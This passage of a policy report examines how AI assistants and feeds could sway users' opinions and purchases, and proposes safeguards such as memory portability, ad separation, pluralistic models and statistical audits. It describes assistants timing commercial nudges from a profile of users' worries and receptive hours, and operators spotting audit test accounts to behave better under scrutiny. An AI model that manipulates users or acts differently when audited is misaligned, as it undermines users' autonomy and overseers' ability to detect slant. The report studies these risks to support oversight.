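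Giving a model a detailed profile of a person has added little to its persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's own explanation of their view and, in some versions, their age, gender and politics. This added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of around 9 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

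An earlier paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found more evidence that tailoring works. Its participants rated AI messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used matched messages. Part of the disagreement may come from the use of persuasiveness ratings, since people can admire a message because they already agree with it, even if it does little to change their views.

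None of these profiles resembled the dossier Muse keeps, which records a user's friends, worries and most receptive hours. The experimenters gave the AI facts it could use to improve an argument. An operator could use a profile to time a suggestion, for instance by recommending shoes on the evening the runner's knee hurts and her salary has arrived. Timing might matter more than content, given how much a lack of openings limited the basic income chatbot.

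### Small shifts in a large audience

A company that has only a slight influence on each user can still change many votes. Suppose 30 million people vote in a referendum and 10 million of them use Courier, the imaginary news assistant. If its slant raises support for one side by 1 percentage point among its users, 100,000 people change sides and the margin shifts by 200,000 votes. That would decide a contest with a margin below about 0.7% of the total vote.

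The basic income experiment produced an estimate of 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Because that interval includes zero, it would be wrong to multiply 1 point by 10 million and report 100,000 changed votes as a finding. A contested election also attracts campaigning from every side, and few people discuss it with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

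Small shifts like these partly cancel out across a country only if the operators lean in different directions. Even when the average shift is small, some people's views can shift more. On X, the algorithm seems to have shifted the views of Republicans and independents while leaving Democrats' views largely unchanged, though the sample was too small to be sure.

The operator can earn a commission on every extra sale, whereas swaying a few votes changes the outcome only in a close election. Operators therefore have a steadier reason to influence shopping than politics, and more opportunities to do so.

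### When one system controls several channels

None of these experiments varied a person's feed, ads and conversations together. Adding their results would be a mistake, because the 0.12 SD from X and the 0.034 from the basic income chatbot were measured on different people and different opinions.

The combined effect could be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because an assistant can't use the same facts to persuade someone whom a feed has already persuaded. It could also be larger, because a claim she saw in her feed that morning may sound familiar when her assistant repeats it, and she may think the feed and the assistant are independent sources. A single operator might also gain by coordinating what she sees. For example, it could show her a story about knee injuries at breakfast, wait for her to ask about it, and show her an ad for shoes that evening.

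A trial could separate these possibilities. Researchers would build one app with a news feed, ads and an assistant, as Velez and colleagues did for chat and a digest. Each of the three channels would be either neutral or slanted. In a slanted channel, 60% of the relevant items would favour one side of a little-known policy question and one of two similar brands, using only accurate claims.

Three channels, each either neutral or slanted, make eight groups. In these groups, each channel would keep its own profile of the user. A ninth group would have all three channels slanted and sharing one profile, so the system could time each message using what it had learned from the other channels. Comparing the ninth group with the fully slanted group among the first eight would measure the effect of coordination alone.

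| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Everyone uses the neutral app, and researchers record opinions and buying habits |
| 5–16 | The nine groups get their settings, with a short survey every week |
| 17 | Final survey of opinions, purchases and whether people noticed a slant |
| 43 | Follow-up survey, after which researchers tell everyone which settings they had |

An experiment with twelve weeks of slanted use would last longer than the experiments on basic income and X. A follow-up six months later would show how much of any effect lasts. Participants would have to agree in advance that the slant would be hidden from them and explained only later.

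To avoid the problem of the one-dollar book, each participant would get a monthly allowance large enough to matter, which they could spend in the app or keep as cash. The main outcomes would be the change in opinion on the policy and the share of spending that goes to the favoured brand. The app would also log every item people saw, so that researchers could tell whether a message had failed to persuade them or had never reached them. In a short quiz, participants would give the other side's best argument, because a slanted feed might make people less informed even if it didn't change their opinions.

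The trial would need about 25,200 people to finish. Judging by the precision of the basic income experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.034 SD effect from one channel requires about 5,600 participants. Detecting an equally large change in that effect when a second channel is also slanted takes four times as many, or 22,400, which is 2,800 in each of the eight groups. The ninth group adds another 2,800. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the basic income experiment, the researchers would have to start with about 31,000.

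Researchers would also randomly choose which side of the policy and which brand each person's app favoured. Half the participants would get a slant one way and half the other, so the trial wouldn't push the public as a whole in either direction.

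## Safeguards against one value system filling a person's media

Such a trial would take most of a year, but operators and regulators can take precautions without waiting for it. Most available measures address one of four failures. Users may find it too hard to leave an assistant, or may not know that somebody has paid for what they see. The assistant may choose from too narrow a range, or its choices may shift so slowly that nobody notices.

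### Taking a memory to another assistant

A user who can take her history with her has less reason to stay with an assistant she distrusts. In 2026 several companies began offering a simple way to transfer that history. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's version, a prompt that the user pastes into her old assistant. The assistant lists what it has stored about her, and she pastes the list into Claude. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes the same method for Gemini, which also accepts chat histories in files of up to 5 GB.

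The weakness is that the old operator's model writes the export. If it leaves something out, such as a note on which nudges get the runner to act, she can't tell. The new model can also drop details when it imports them. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that Claude's memory focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details, so the runner might have to tell it about her knee again.

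European law has given people a right to take their data elsewhere since 2018, but companies have been slow to make it useful. Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags (2024) requested data from 129 online services in three consecutive years, and only 16% provided a compliant export every time. The law also covers direct transfers between companies. These were still rare in March 2026, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). In April, Google's help page listed its import tool as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

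A company can also give customers all the data the law requires, and they may still find it hard to leave. *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of Michael, who wants to leave a large music service for a start-up that pays artists better. He downloads his listening history, but the start-up can't turn the long list of song titles into the taste profile his old service had built. He wonders whether saving €3 a month is worth the trouble of starting again.

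It is less clear how much Michael loses by starting again. In *Fairness for niche users and providers*, McKinnie and Canel (2025) simulated 6,040 film viewers, a few of whom preferred horror. With one general recommender, the horror fans' suggestions scored an average of 0.25 for matching their tastes. When they could switch to a specialist, the score rose to between 0.50 and 0.53, whether or not their profiles moved with them. The simulation covers only films and two recommenders, but it suggests that having a different service to move to can matter more than bringing the old profile.

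More data improves predictions somewhat. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict 15 people's later purchases from their Amazon records. The agents' top five predictions included at least one actual purchase 86.6% of the time, and 90.0% of the time when the agents also had the person's Google data.

A portable profile can also carry over the old assistant's slant. If Courier has shown a user the employer's side for two years, her history will make it look as if she likes reading it, and a new assistant may give her more. She needs to be able to leave parts of that history out of the transfer. *Selective Memory*, a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, comes close to allowing this. It runs on the user's own computer, flags sensitive conversations in an exported file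 and lets her choose which to transfer. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) notes that the tool still requires users to install Python and review conversations one at a time.

The main drawback of portability is the risk to privacy. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* analysed donated ChatGPT data and found that 28% of stored memories contained personal data and 52% contained psychological information. Once a person uploads their chats to another company, that company's terms apply, and Google says it uses imported chats to train its models.

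A common format would make transfers more reliable. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Open infrastructure* describes one for exported AI conversations. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and Notion are developing standards for sharing a customer's information between agents. Google and Meta, which own the largest feeds, are not among the four.

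### What choice screens have achieved

A person can also be stuck with an assistant because it came with her phone. Regulators have mostly responded to defaults with choice screens, which make users pick a product from a list. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, found that choice screens for browsers and search engines typically shifted market shares by less than 2%.

*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox use in the EU, where phones had to start showing a browser choice screen in March 2024, with its use in 43 other countries. From the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones than it would have been without the rule, and 12% higher on Android phones. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

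These results are compatible, because a small product can double its users without changing the overall market much. If a browser starts with 1% of users, a rise of 113% takes it to about 2.1%. That could keep a small competitor in business, but it would have little effect on the leading company.

A company can follow such a rule without giving up much, as the difference between iPhones and Android phones shows. Apple showed the choice screen to existing iPhone users and later removed the "Not Now" button. Android phones mostly showed it only during the set-up of a new or reset device, and Chrome's icon usually stayed at the bottom of the home screen whatever the user chose. An assistant's operator could similarly offer a choice once and leave the side button unchanged. Regulators also need patience, as Firefox use in the first month rose by about 12% on iPhones and not at all on Android.

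Allcott and colleagues suggest another design, in which people try an alternative before choosing, because they found that people often like a search engine more after using it. In their model, starting every browser with Bing and asking users to choose later cut Google's share by 15 percentage points and left users about as well off as before. Making Bing the permanent default moved more people to Bing, but it cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year because many strongly preferred Google.

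A two-week trial of a second assistant could work in a similar way, though the user would have to share more data than in a trial of Bing. An assistant that rearranges meetings has to read her email and calendar. Bologa (2026) argues in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* that users should get this choice without unknowingly giving up the privacy protections they may have bought the phone for. A trial could therefore begin with news and entertainment, which need less access.

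Better portability and fairer defaults help only if the alternatives differ.

### Payments that influence what people see

Labels are the most familiar remedy for hidden payments, but they had little effect on their own in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books. A better label would name the payer, give the amount and show what the assistant would have recommended without the payment. It should also stay attached when an agent repeats sponsored text from a publisher's page. If the rule is loosely worded, a company could comply by putting "may contain commercial content" on every answer, and readers still couldn't tell which recommendations were paid for.

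A stronger measure is to separate the advertising system from the model that writes answers, as OpenAI says it does. The model then never receives bids, commission rates or a list of advertisers. But advertising can still influence the model through training. If an operator trains its model to produce more of the answers that lead people to click an ad, the model might start mentioning shoes whenever someone asks about knees, without ever having seen an ad. A proper separation would therefore also cover training data.

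The operator could demonstrate the separation by switching off all advertising, including its influence on training, for a random group of users. Outsiders trying to measure commercial influence lack this comparison group. If the assistant recommends a shoe in 22% of ordinary conversations and 20% of those without advertising, about 6,500 conversations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large operator handles that many in moments. Maintaining a second model without ad-influenced training would cost much more than collecting the conversations, and an auditor would have to confirm that the second group was free of advertising.

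Self-preferencing needs a different test, because no advertiser is involved. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes Powermeter, a browser extension that rearranges search results on people's screens and measures how their clicks change. This shows how much traffic Google or Bing could redirect by changing the order. Researchers could use a similar tool to estimate how much a pair of shoes gains from being first in an assistant's list, although it couldn't show why the assistant put that pair first.

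Regulators could also limit the information used to tailor ads. The simplest rule would let an operator match an ad to the current conversation but not to earlier ones. Ads would probably earn less, so free services might get worse or show more of them. The operator could still get around the rule by inferring the same facts from other sources, such as the rehabilitation videos someone watches on Instagram.

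These measures all target commercial motives, so they can't correct a slant that several models picked up in training without anyone paying for it.

### Widening the selection

The most direct way to broaden a briefing is to penalise repetition when ranking articles. The software picks the best item first, then lowers the score of every other item according to how closely it resembles those already chosen:

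adjusted score = relevance − (0.3 × similarity to the chosen item)

Suppose the first article in a feed about a strike gives the employer's account, and the system scores each remaining article by its relevance minus 0.3 times its similarity to the first. A second article with the same account has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.9, so it scores 0.61. The union's statement has a relevance of only 0.75 but a similarity of 0.2, so it scores 0.69 and takes second place.

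How varied a briefing appears depends on how the software measures similarity. A language model may rate two articles about a strike as very different because one covers stranded commuters and the other covers falling share prices, even though both leave out the strikers. An operator could then report that the briefing is varied. Evidence about the effects on readers is also limited. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X moved hostile posts within people's feeds and didn't test a wider range of views.

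User controls leave more of the decision to the reader. She might set her briefing to include a report from each side of any dispute, or more local news. But many people never change a setting. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of search users persistently ignore the option to switch, even when they would prefer the alternative. The default therefore matters more than the number of controls. Operators should also have to show how much each control changes what people see, since one that moves the union's share from 40% to 41% has little effect.

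**A second model.** An assistant could send contested questions to a model from another developer and show both answers, or ask the second model what the first left out. This would add some cost and delay, and its value depends on how different the models are. If each model omits the union's position from 20% of its answers and their omissions are independent, both leave it out only 4% of the time. If their omissions instead have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example of tilted channels, both leave it out 13.6% of the time, and the second model prevents about a third of the omissions instead of four-fifths.

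An operator could weaken this safeguard by choosing a second model built on the same open-weight model as its own, or by treating very few questions as contested. When the topic is a strike, retrieving the union's own statement may be better than asking another model to guess what the union thinks.

Developers can also train a single model to handle disagreement better. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers together. A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as people in a given population would, so if 40% of them support a strike, about 40% of its answers do too.

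Distributional, Overton and steerable pluralism suit different problems. A distributional model would spread views across the public, but someone who asks once gets only one of them. An Overton-pluralistic answer gives that person several at once. A steerable model helps people who already know which perspective they are missing.

Sorensen and colleagues also found that standard alignment training can make a model's answers less like the spread of human opinion. Later, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked Americans whether eight models' answers represented their views. The models averaged 0.35 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that an answer covers every viewpoint, so current models leave out many viewpoints.

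Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. CHAI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. If 90% of the employer's supporters and 30% of the union's approve of one answer, while 65% and 60% approve of another, the second is more neutral. Auditors can measure approval, but it doesn't show whether an answer is accurate, and a side that rejects a true statement could push it out of the answer. The operator can also influence the result by deciding who counts as a side, since the strike may matter just as much to passengers or non-union workers.

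Making each model balanced can conflict with keeping models different, because if companies adopt the same test of neutrality, their models will share its omissions. Fisher (2025) describes a different approach, in which neutrality comes from having a variety of systems. That protects the public as a whole, but someone who uses only one assistant still gets its slant. A practical compromise would be for each assistant to present several views and for companies to choose those views independently.

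A Lawfare article argues that no neutral baseline exists for a general-purpose model and that regulators will do better to assess specific uses. For example, checking how often a model's briefings on a strike quote both the employer and the union is easier than defining what would make the model neutral about everything.

### Catching a gradual shift

To notice a gradual change, a user first needs a log of what her assistant showed her. The log needs to include each item's source, any payment behind it and the main alternatives the assistant passed over. Muse's audit trail can omit those alternatives. Because the log would also be a sensitive record of her reading, she should be able to keep it on her own device.

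Auditors can also create test accounts, give them different habits and ask identical questions from each. The answers are easy to compare, but the accounts lack the years of messages that shape a real person's recommendations. An operator might also recognise the accounts and behave better towards them, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to cut emissions when they detected a test.

Real users can fill that gap by donating their data. *Beyond Competition*, from CSMaP, New York University's centre for research on social media and politics, argues that policymakers should design data portability to support research as well as competition. The Data Transfer Initiative has built a prototype called Pardner that transfers volunteers' data directly to a research centre. Wang and colleagues gave participants more privacy by having them analyse their records on their own computers and report only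 summary results. Volunteers may differ from other users, so researchers would need to combine donated data with data from test accounts.

Outside researchers have started monitoring AI systems. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, studied how AI models use and distribute Canadian journalism, and the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Mapping Information Pluralism on AI Systems* describes a project on which sources the systems make visible. Dragomir sorts the evidence by how easily outsiders can get it. Outsiders can already see which sources an answer cites and which crawlers a publisher blocks, but training data and internal alignment work are largely hidden. He argues that regulators can act on what is visible without waiting for the rest. If an assistant's choices shifted gradually, regulators could prove the change before knowing its cause.

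### How many items an audit needs

Suppose the union's side normally makes up 50% of the items about a strike, and auditors want to know whether an operator has moved it to 55%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real shift. The number of independent items they need is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 783

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Someone who sees two relevant items a day would need more than a year to collect 783. Even that would not be enough, because her assistant chooses all of the items using the same profile, so they are not independent.

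If auditors take m items from each account, and items from the same account have a correlation of r, they must multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 20 items per account and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Other practical problems also increase the required sample size.

| What the auditors face | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Independent items and a known starting share of 50% | 783 |
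| Software that assigns 10% of items to the wrong side at random | About 1,225 |
| 20 items per account, with a correlation of 0.05 | About 1,530, from 77 accounts |
| A starting share that they also have to measure | About 1,565 before and 1,565 after |
| 20 items per account, with a correlation of 0.2 | About 3,760, from 188 accounts |

Following one person for longer can't replace recruiting more people. If the correlation between items shown to the same person is 0.05, auditors can never learn more about the operator from her items than from 20 independent ones. Auditors can save some effort by following the same accounts before and after a suspected change, because each account's steady leanings then largely cancel out.

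Auditors can compensate for random labelling mistakes by labelling more articles, but this doesn't correct a bias shared by the AI choosing the feed and the language model judging which side each article favours. If both treat the employer's account of a labour dispute as neutral, auditors could label a million articles and miss the slant. They need people from both sides of the dispute to check a sample of the labels.

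A regulator should pick the audit topics at random and keep them secret until the audit is over. An operator that knows the audit will cover strikes can balance its strike coverage and change nothing else. Operators can also game public scorecards. Srinivasan proposes publishing the share of an assistant's answers that include attributed sources. This measure is useful, but an operator could score 100% by linking every answer to the same employer.

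### Auditing news, ads and entertainment together

An audit that covers only news can miss much of what a person sees. Suppose a user spends five minutes on a briefing that is evenly split between the employer and the union, then watches 50 minutes of a drama in which 60% of the relevant scenes favour the employer. Weighted by time, about 59% of that material favours the employer, but an audit of the news alone would show no imbalance.

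Small shifts are also easier to detect when an audit combines the feed, ads and entertainment. If an operator moves the balance from 50% to 55% in all three, an audit of 300 independent items from any one of them has about a 41% chance of detecting the shift. Combining the 900 items from all three raises the chance to about 85%. Running three separate tests would also increase the risk of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

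Auditors should publish separate results for feeds, ads and entertainment, because opposite slants can cancel out in a combined score. They should also follow the same accounts across all three. Otherwise they would miss, for example, the assistant showing someone a drama about an injured runner to prepare them for a shoe ad.

Entertainment will be the hardest part to audit. Auditors can check whether an article quotes the union, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a comedy makes a union official look foolish. Scripts written for a single viewer are harder still, since auditors would need viewers to donate them. An audit could begin with simpler measures, such as who produced each film, which characters belong to a union and who gets what they want at the end.

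### A public-service assistant

Audits can expose a slant, but users then need a better alternative. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) wants the British government to back a public-interest AI news service led by the BBC. Such a service could help even people who never open it if other assistants used it as a source on contested questions. A non-profit could offer something similar, funded by members or donations instead of a government.

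A public broadcaster's assistant would be useful mainly for its independence from the commercial models. In the earlier example, three assistants whose tilts had a correlation of 0.6 gave as much protection as about 1.36 independent ones. Adding a fourth with the same correlation would raise that only to 1.43, while adding a fully independent one would raise it to about 2.1 if people relied on all four equally. The broadcaster would provide little of this benefit if it simply put its name on one of the existing models.

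The BBC could gain independence by choosing its own sources, employing editors to check the results and retraining a model on its own archive. That would cost much more than licensing a finished assistant. A ministry that controlled the budget could also pressure the editors, so the service would need secure funding and a board that ministers couldn't dismiss. Because the BBC is so large, a successful BBC assistant might reduce the number of voices people hear. Requiring it to cite other publishers prominently would lower that risk.

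The table shows what the measures can do about each meaning of "single".

| Measure | One assistant per person | One operator across many people | One value system shared by rivals | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable memory | Makes it easier to leave or add another | Weakens the operator's hold | No effect | The old slant may travel with the profile |
| Choice screens and trials | Can introduce her to an alternative | Help small rivals if most users see them | No effect | She needs a reason to switch |
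| Ad labels and separation | Reduce paid influence | Reduce paid influence | No effect | Slants that nobody paid for |
| Varied ranking and user controls | Broaden what she sees | Work if the operator sets good defaults | Weak if the software misses the same differences | Someone must define variety |
| A second developer's model | Adds a check | Adds an outside source | Helps only as far as the models differ | Both may omit the same fact |
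| Pluralistic alignment | Puts more views in one answer | Can reach every user | Helps unless companies exclude the same views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Logs and combined audits | Reveal what she was shown | Reveal shifts across the public | Work if auditors compare operators and check labels independently | Finding a slant doesn't correct it |
| Public-service assistant | Offers another source | Adds a non-commercial competitor | Helps if its model and editors are independent | Political pressure and low use |
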